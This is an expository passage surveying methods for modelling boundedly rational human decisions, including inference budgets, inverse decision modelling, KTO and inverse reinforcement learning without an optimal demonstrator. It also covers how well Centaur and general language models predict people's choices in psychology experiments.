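A habit can be consistent without any explanation of where it comes from. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, model one cause, which is that people stop planning too early. Each person has a budget b, the number of planning steps they take before acting, and it can vary from move to move:

P(action) = Σ P(b) · P(action | planning for b steps)

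The chess player in the earlier example, who looked two moves ahead, took a pawn and so lost the queen 73% of the time. If a player looks only two moves ahead on 30% of turns and further on the rest, the formula predicts that they will make this mistake 22% of the time, but will still rarely leave the queen where the opponent can take it at once.

Estimating the budget would normally mean running the planner separately for every possible value. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using planners that can stop at any point with a usable answer, so planning for ten steps also produces the answers for one to nine steps.

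The first test used mazes with five exits and simulated walkers that planned 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The budget model predicted 44% of moves correctly, compared with 20% for a noisy-rational model with a fitted β and 16% for a planner that always looked 20 steps ahead. It also recovered the walkers' budgets almost perfectly, while the fitted β was about the same for all of them. Because the simulated walkers followed the budget model exactly, the test shows that the method can recover budgets but doesn't show that people have them.

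The other two tests used human data. In the first, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. The speaker might call a purple patch "blue" because another patch is a more obvious purple. The budget in this task is the number of rounds of reasoning about what the other player will think. The second used chess games. Across the three tasks, the budget model matched or outperformed the noisy-rational one, and the inferred budgets correlated with players' skill and the difficulty of the task.

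A designer who uses this method has to choose the planning procedure. If people prune unpleasant branches, as volunteers did in an experiment by Huys and colleagues, a model that searches every branch to the same depth, and varies only that depth, will lead to wrong inferences from some of their choices.

### Starting from a known goal

The methods so far add errors to a model whose main use is to find out what people want. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, turn the problem round. The researcher states what the person ought to be pursuing, and the data show how the person falls short. In the version they call inverse bounded rational control, the person maximises

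expected reward − c₁ · effort of deciding − c₂ · distortion of beliefs − c₃ · surprise

The first cost measures how far the person's choices depart from a default, such as a clinical guideline. Someone with a low c₁ takes the best action whatever the default. The second cost measures how far their beliefs about the world depart from neutral ones. Someone with a low positive c₂ is an optimist, who gives extra weight to versions of the world with more reward, and someone with a negative c₂ is a pessimist. The third cost measures how much new evidence changes their beliefs, and someone with a high c₃ avoids surprises.

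A simulation of doctors illustrates this. Half the patients are ill, and each test is right 70% of the time. A doctor loses 1 point per test, gains 10 for a correct diagnosis and loses 36 for a wrong one. A neutral doctor diagnoses illness after three positive tests in a row, when the probability of illness is 93%. Two other doctors diagnose it after two, when the probability is 84%. One is an optimist who overestimates what the tests reveal, while the other reads them correctly but dislikes surprises and so stops early.

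Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which treated both doctors as perfectly rational, wrongly implied that they cared too little about errors. It estimated the loss from a wrong diagnosis at 2.7 times the gain from a correct one for the first doctor and 2.6 times for the second, when the true figure was 3.6. It also missed the difference between the doctors, which inverse bounded rational control identified. That difference could matter to a hospital, because only the first doctor needs better information about the tests.

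Jarrett and colleagues also analysed the records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, where clinicians decided whether to order brain scans. The estimate of c₂ was 3.9 for all patients, but 602 for patients with a genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for people over 75. A higher value means beliefs closer to neutral, so clinicians seemed less optimistic about these groups. Jarrett and colleagues note that this agrees with medical knowledge about who is at risk.

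The estimates depend on the reward the researchers specified, in which a scan subtracts 1 and reaching 90% certainty adds 2.5. If clinicians placed a different value on certainty for older patients, this could appear in the estimates as a difference in optimism. Behaviour alone isn't enough to separate goals from errors. Fixing the goal gets around this problem, but any mistake about the goal then affects the estimate of the errors. Jarrett and colleagues accept this, and describe their parameters as a way of interpreting behaviour rather than a theory of how clinicians think.

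### A training objective based on prospect theory

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, bring a known human bias into language-model training. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. It learns from single answers marked good or bad, such as a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, so developers don't need to collect comparisons. As in direct preference optimisation (DPO), the implied reward r of an answer is the logarithm of how much more probable training has made it. KTO borrows the idea of gains and losses around a reference point from prospect theory:

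value = λ_good · logistic(τ · (r − z)) for a good answer

value = λ_bad · logistic(τ · (z − r)) for a bad answer

The reference point z is roughly the average reward of the answers the model would give. Training raises the total value, and developers can use the two λs to weight good and bad answers differently. The logistic curve replaces prospect theory's value function, which made training numerically unstable.

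In KTO with τ = 1, a thumbs-up for an answer 5 below the reference point affects the model only about 3% as much as one for an answer at the reference point. In Bradley–Terry training, by contrast, the labels to which the model assigned the lowest probability have the largest effect. KTO therefore gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict what the model has learned, which is helpful if those labels are mistakes but harmful if they are corrections.

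KTO matched or beat DPO on models with between 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, even when the researchers made its training data by splitting DPO's pairs into single answers. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. Developers still use KTO, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

KTO's success is weak evidence that annotators follow prospect theory, because developers choose the λs and τ to make training work rather than by measuring anyone's loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave out probability weighting, arguing that people never see the probabilities of a language model's answers. By their definition, DPO also belongs to the family of methods that reflect human biases, although its designers started from Bradley–Terry. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no method in the family is best everywhere.

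### Learning the errors from data

All these methods require someone to identify the error first, and misidentifying it can lead to strange conclusions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a model that attributes the delay to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student can spend another night writing.

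The researchers instead train a neural network to plan as the person does, errors included. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs the person's policy. Once it has learned how the person plans, they adjust the reward until the network's output matches the observed behaviour.

Since behaviour alone can't separate goals from errors, one study tried two extra assumptions. In the first version, the learner was given the reward in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks and had to infer the rest. In the second, it was given none of the rewards, but its network started as an imitation of a perfect planner and then adapted. Both versions assume that a person makes the same kinds of error in every task.

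The simulated people walked around grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, overconfident or underconfident. Half of them also made random errors. The table gives the reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goal.

| What the learner assumed about the person | Average share of the best possible reward |
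|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | 67.0% |
| Noisy-rational | 79.7% |
| Errors learned, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Errors learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Errors learned with neither form of help | 2.6% |

Without some assumption about the person's competence or goals, the learner found almost nothing, as the last row shows. This is the impossibility theorem in practice.

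All five rows use the same kind of neural network, which only approximates real planning. When the person was optimal, an exact planning calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered about 87%. Shah and colleagues therefore concluded that the gain from learning the errors was smaller than the loss from giving up exact planning.

Their detailed results make the conclusion less general. For two kinds of people, who gave in to temptation or planned around it but made no random errors, the exact calculation recovered more than 96% without allowing for the bias, compared with about 91% when the learner worked from known rewards. But the exact calculation averaged 71.9% over everyone, well below the learned planners. Exact planning helped more than knowing the bias when people acted consistently, but it helped much less when they were also erratic. The networks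 date from 2019, so their approximation error may have changed.

### Goals without a theory of errors

A method from 2026 avoids describing the errors at all. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only a limit on how much each person loses by their mistakes. They keep every reward function that satisfies

best possible total − person's total ≤ person's limit

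for every person they observe. If someone takes the coffee and can't be losing more than 0.5 by it, for example, no other drink on the table can be worth over 0.5 more than coffee. Each new person can rule out further reward functions but can't bring any back.

This method can work even if nobody is close to optimal, provided people are competent at different things. In one test, a grid had 20 shortcuts and each simulated person knew only one of them. Kim and colleagues scored the truly best route under the inferred reward and measured how far it fell short of the highest possible score. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one person to 0.043 with 20. With the maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treats whatever most people do as desirable, and most people walked past each shortcut.

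They found a similar pattern with a small language model and arithmetic problems that required up to five tools. Each simulated demonstrator could use only one tool and made dummy calls to the rest. The learned scores ranked the correct solution above a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method. Giving every answer the same score would have achieved 50%.

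The inequality alone isn't enough, since a reward function that gives everything the same value always satisfies it. Kim and colleagues choose among the reward functions that satisfy it by picking the one that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline known to be worse, such as a language model before fine-tuning. This brings back a mild assumption that people are competent. The designer also has to supply the limits, and often won't know them. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking the results. A limit that is too tight for even one person can rule out the true reward function, and more data won't restore it.

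## Do models trained on human data predict people better?

A designer who only needs to know what people will do can train a model on recorded choices without a theory of errors. Behaviour cloning does this for a single game, and since 2024 researchers have trained language models on choices from many psychology experiments at once. A simpler option is to ask a general-purpose language model to guess what somebody will do, without training it specially on choices.

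### Centaur

The best-known model trained on recorded choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They gathered 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. The text might describe two slot machines, then list which one the person chose each time and how many points they won. The collection, called Psych-101, also covers memory tests, planning tasks and the gambles in choices13k.

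The researchers started with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They kept those fixed, added a much smaller set of new ones called an adapter, and trained the adapter to predict people's responses. They trained on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the other 10%. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with leading psychological models, such as prospect theory for gambles.

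The first row of the table gives the results for the new participants, and the other rows come from experiments outside the training data. Each figure is the typical probability that a model assigned to what the person did.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
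| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur predicted new participants better than the psychological models in all but one experiment. Some of this advantage may come from its input, which includes everything the person did earlier in the session. Prospect theory, for example, doesn't use that history, so it can't predict that a person who keeps pressing the same key will press it again.

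The new cover story was a fairly easy test, since it only replaced spaceships with magic carpets in a planning task that Centaur had trained on. The psychological model for the slot machines did badly because it transferred poorly from two machines to three. The logic questions came from a subject the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data. Centaur predicted people's answers to these better than Llama too, but neither model did well.

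Centaur can also generate whole sessions by itself. In one slot-machine game it earned about as many points as people did, and in a planning task its sessions showed a mixture of planning and habit similar to people's. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, used the uncertainty of the model's predictions to estimate how long people took to respond. These estimates accounted for 58% of the variation in nearly four million response times, compared with 38% for estimates based on the psychological models' uncertainty.

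### Does Centaur use the task?

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was using patterns in people's key presses, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, instead of the content of the task. They retested it on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. They removed the instructions in one version, removed everything except the past choices in another, and replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J in a third.

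Centaur still predicted people better than the psychological models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false. It did so on two of the four when it was given only people's past choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions.

The result with the false instructions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rest of the text still showed the participant pressing other keys. A good predictor of the participant's next choice should therefore ignore an instruction to press J. Centaur also predicted choices significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it must use some of what Liu and Ding removed.

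Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a more detailed test on 27 experiments, using smaller models trained in the same way. They measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained when they removed information. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of that advantage. When Oh and Gobet cut the instructions to a minimum and replaced what people saw and won with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", the models did worse than chance. The models could predict people's behaviour from past choices alone in two tasks that earlier critics had examined, but not on average.

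A model that had only lost information should do no worse than chance. The worse-than-chance scores suggest that the altered text was also too unlike the training data, so the test probably overstates how much the models normally rely on the missing details. Still, the result is hard to explain if the models used only the sequence of key presses.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier parts of each session in two experiments. In one, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and the order of the questions carried no information. Shuffling hardly changed the predictions in that experiment, but it did change them in the other, where each offer depended on the person's previous answer.

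### Prediction without explanation

Another objection applies even if Centaur uses the right information. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. Centaur could probably fit any sufficiently regular data, whether or not the data came from people.

Centaur also behaves unlike a person in some ways. The University of Bristol's news item *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found considerable differences between Centaur and people in short-term memory and reaction times. According to a news report in Science (2025), critics pointed out that Centaur could recall too many digits and respond with superhuman speed. The earlier result on response times doesn't address the criticism about speed, because it was based on how uncertain Centaur's predictions were,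 not on times that Centaur produced.

These failures matter less to a designer who only wants to predict the next choice in a familiar task, but they show that a model can predict people accurately in one kind of test and still not behave like them in another.

A model that doesn't explain behaviour can still help researchers find an explanation. The Centaur team tried this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model generated a possible rule, that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted people's choices better than the three explanations in the original study, but not as well as Centaur.

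The team then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule got wrong. People had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A weighted average of the two considerations fitted the data about as well as Centaur did, and unlike Centaur, it is a formula that people can understand.

### Smaller models

Centaur's accuracy on familiar experiments doesn't depend on its size. Oh and Gobet trained 14 models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. With a large enough adapter, a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted new participants as well as their 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur. With adapters of equal size, the eight models they compared most closely assigned people's choices a typical probability of 58% to 60%.

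Doubling the amount of data from the same experiments also helped less each time. The models may be close to the noise ceiling, which is the limit on how well anyone could predict choices in these experiments, given that people don't always make the same choice twice. Oh and Gobet suggest using small models to estimate this ceiling, because the gap between a theory's accuracy and the ceiling shows how much of people's behaviour the theory still has to explain.

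Model size matters much more for new experiments. On 18 experiments outside the training data, the same eight models scored between 36% and 45%, and the larger ones did better. Only three of the 14 trained models beat the best ordinary language model, which had 14 billion parameters and no training on Psych-101. A designer therefore can't assume that a model that predicts people well in familiar situations will do so in new ones. Oh and Gobet didn't test whether a wider range of experiments would help more than extra participants, though their results suggest it would.

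### Asking language models to guess

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues tested general language models on 9,831 of the choices13k problems. They asked each model which gamble a participant would choose, either directly or after reasoning step by step. They then compared the predictions with people's choices and with the simple rule of taking the gamble with the higher average payout.

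| Model | Direct: correlation with people | Direct: correlation with the rule | Step by step: correlation with people | Step by step: correlation with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Not tested | Not tested | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

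When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it predicted that people would maximise their average winnings far more consistently than they did. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule of maximising average winnings.

Part of the difference between 0.94 and 0.48 arises because the rule and the step-by-step predictions always pick one gamble outright, while the human data are shares such as 70%. If those shares were spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the majority always favoured the higher average payout, the correlation would be 0.87 instead of 1. That is still much higher than 0.48, so random error alone doesn't explain the difference.

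The step-by-step predictions were also more useful than the rule they resembled. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's choices, so they contained some information about where people depart from the rule. But they poorly predicted how many people would choose each gamble. For GPT-4 Turbo, step-by-step reasoning slightly raised the correlation with people's choices but also increased the average squared error, from 0.137 to 0.160.

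Direct answers were wrong in different ways. GPT-4 Turbo's were best described as sometimes taking the probabilities at face value and sometimes ignoring them. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

The result was very different for the inverse task, inferring people's preferences from their choices. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 47 observations from Alan Jern's study of how people make these inferences, and its step-by-step judgements had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the human participants. People also tend to interpret others as more rational than they are, so a model that does the same will agree with them.

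This agreement could make an assistant's mistakes hard to notice, because the people reading its answers would tend to make the same ones.

### Newer language models

All the models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.1, on several versions of three choices between gambles. The leading models that reason before they answer followed the higher average payout almost perfectly (correlations of 0.86 to 1), while the leading conversational models had correlations below 0.5. The correlation for 360 Americans who faced the same choices was 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles that tend to lead people away from the higher average payout.

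No leading model behaved much like the human participants, and the highest correlation with their choices was 0.42. Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggest that this difference comes from training in mathematical reasoning. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that models scored as more rational when they reasoned first.

Ge and colleagues asked the models what they would choose themselves. A model could maximise its own winnings and still predict correctly that people won't, so the study doesn't show whether newer models overestimate other people's rationality. Its results are still a reason not to use a model's own choices in place of a person's. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) supports the same caution for games. In games such as guessing two-thirds of the average, language models choose closer to the Nash equilibrium than people do. According to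 the paper, they are reliable stand-ins only where people depart little from the rational choice.

Post-training seems to be part of the problem. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then post-train it to follow instructions, reason or handle images. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on Psych-201, a new collection of almost 26 million responses from 208,000 participants. The base models predicted people better in nearly every comparison.

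The average difference was small, at about 0.1 standard deviations, but it was larger in newer models. In Alibaba's Qwen family, training a model to follow instructions made its predictions of people worse by 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation and by 0.16 in version 3.5. The single most probable answer from post-trained models also matched people less often, so overconfidence alone does not explain the difference.

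Post-training doesn't have to have this effect. After further training, Centaur predicted people better by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments outside its training data. It was trained to match what people did, while assistants are trained to give correct and helpful answers.

### Right choices for different reasons

Even when a language model's choices change as people's do, the model may be responding to different things. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested 12 models in 140,000 trials. Each trial offered two products, such as jars of jam, one standard and the other better but more expensive. They varied the setting to make the purchase seem like either a treat or a routine errand.

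They based their predictions on a theory in which people judge each product by

value = a · quality − b · price

According to the theory, people who see a purchase as a treat give more weight to quality and less to price, so they are more likely to buy the expensive jam and less likely to be put off if its price rises.

Every model chose the expensive product more often when the purchase seemed like a treat, the average model more than twice as often. To find out why, the researchers varied the prices and qualities slightly and estimated both weights for ten of the models. Both weights shifted as the theory predicts in only 26% of the combinations of model and setting, compared with the 25% expected if each weight were equally likely to move either way. Only one weight shifted as predicted in another 62%, and neither did in the remaining 12%.

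A shop could therefore use such a model to correctly predict that customers will buy more of the expensive jam before a holiday, but the same model could mislead the shop about how many customers a higher price would put off. The study did not test people on the same questions, so the comparison relies on the theory and earlier experiments for how people behave.

### Digital twins and survey respondents

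Predicting what a particular person will do is harder than predicting what a group will do. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes two common ways to use a language model to predict an individual's responses. One is to give the model the person's background, such as age, gender and education, and ask how someone like that would respond. The other is to give it the person's earlier survey answers, interviews and other records, which makes it a "digital twin" of that person.

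Background details alone seem to add very little. Binz and colleagues added participants' age, nationality, education and other details, including questionnaire results where available, to the start of the Psych-201 transcripts. This changed prediction accuracy by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction, and made no real difference even in studies of development, where age is known to affect behaviour. The transcripts already contained the person's earlier choices, which may have made the background details redundant.

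*Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) used language models to predict people's incomes and how much money they would want for giving up various goods. Personal information beyond demographics significantly improved the predictions, and fine-tuning improved them further. Rewording the prompt made little difference. Accuracy varied between goods and between demographic groups.

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can do this without knowing anything about the individual. If 70% of people prefer the first story, a model that always picks the majority's favourite will agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen people will agree only 58% of the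 time (0.7² + 0.3²). The result is therefore more useful to a researcher who wants to know what people prefer on average than to an assistant advising one person.

*Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (Aguiar, 2026) offers better evidence that a model can learn about an individual. Aguiar used a Google model that is designed for tables of data instead of text and was trained only on artificial tables. The human data came from 1,000 American adults, who made choices about risk, delayed payments, losses and sharing money. Aguiar hid one person's answers on one of these subjects, and the model had to predict them from that person's other answers and from 100 other people's answers to the same questions.

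For people it had no earlier data on, the model's error was 17% lower than the error from always guessing the typical answer. The improvement disappeared when Aguiar shuffled the other answers between people, so it must have come from consistent differences between individuals. Demographic details barely improved the predictions.

Aguiar then replaced the last stage of the model with a version of the noisy-rational formula. Each question was a list of choices, and the answer was the row where the person switched from one option to the other. The new stage gave each person an ideal row for each question and assigned lower values to rows farther from it. This rule, with the same coefficients for every person, kept 85% of the original model's improvement over guessing the typical answer.

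### What a forecast leaves out

The success of Aguiar's formula doesn't show that it has found what people want, because the ideal row is the model's best estimate of where the person will switch. If someone switches in the wrong place because they misunderstood the odds, the misunderstanding becomes part of their "utility". Aguiar limits the claim to ranking the possible answers in the experiment, and says that judging people's welfare in new choices would require further assumptions.

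A model can predict people's answers correctly without showing which ones are mistakes, as Oprea's boxes illustrate. Suppose someone values a 90% chance of $25 at $18, and also values a certain $22.50 at $18 because the question presents it as 100 boxes whose amounts must be averaged. A model with enough data could predict both answers. An assistant that accepted $18 on the person's behalf might be respecting their dislike of risk in the first case, but would lose them $4.50 in the second. We can tell that the second answer is a mistake only because we know what the boxes pay.

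More data won't remove this limitation. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes complete knowledge of behaviour, and even a perfect version of Centaur would provide no more than that.

A designer could try to use such a model to infer a person's goal, by describing the same situation with several different goals and finding which one makes the person's behaviour most probable. This would work only if the model's predictions changed with the stated goal in the same way as people's behaviour does. Experiments like those in Psych-101 provide limited evidence of that, because many of them give everyone much the same goal, such as earning points or answering correctly.
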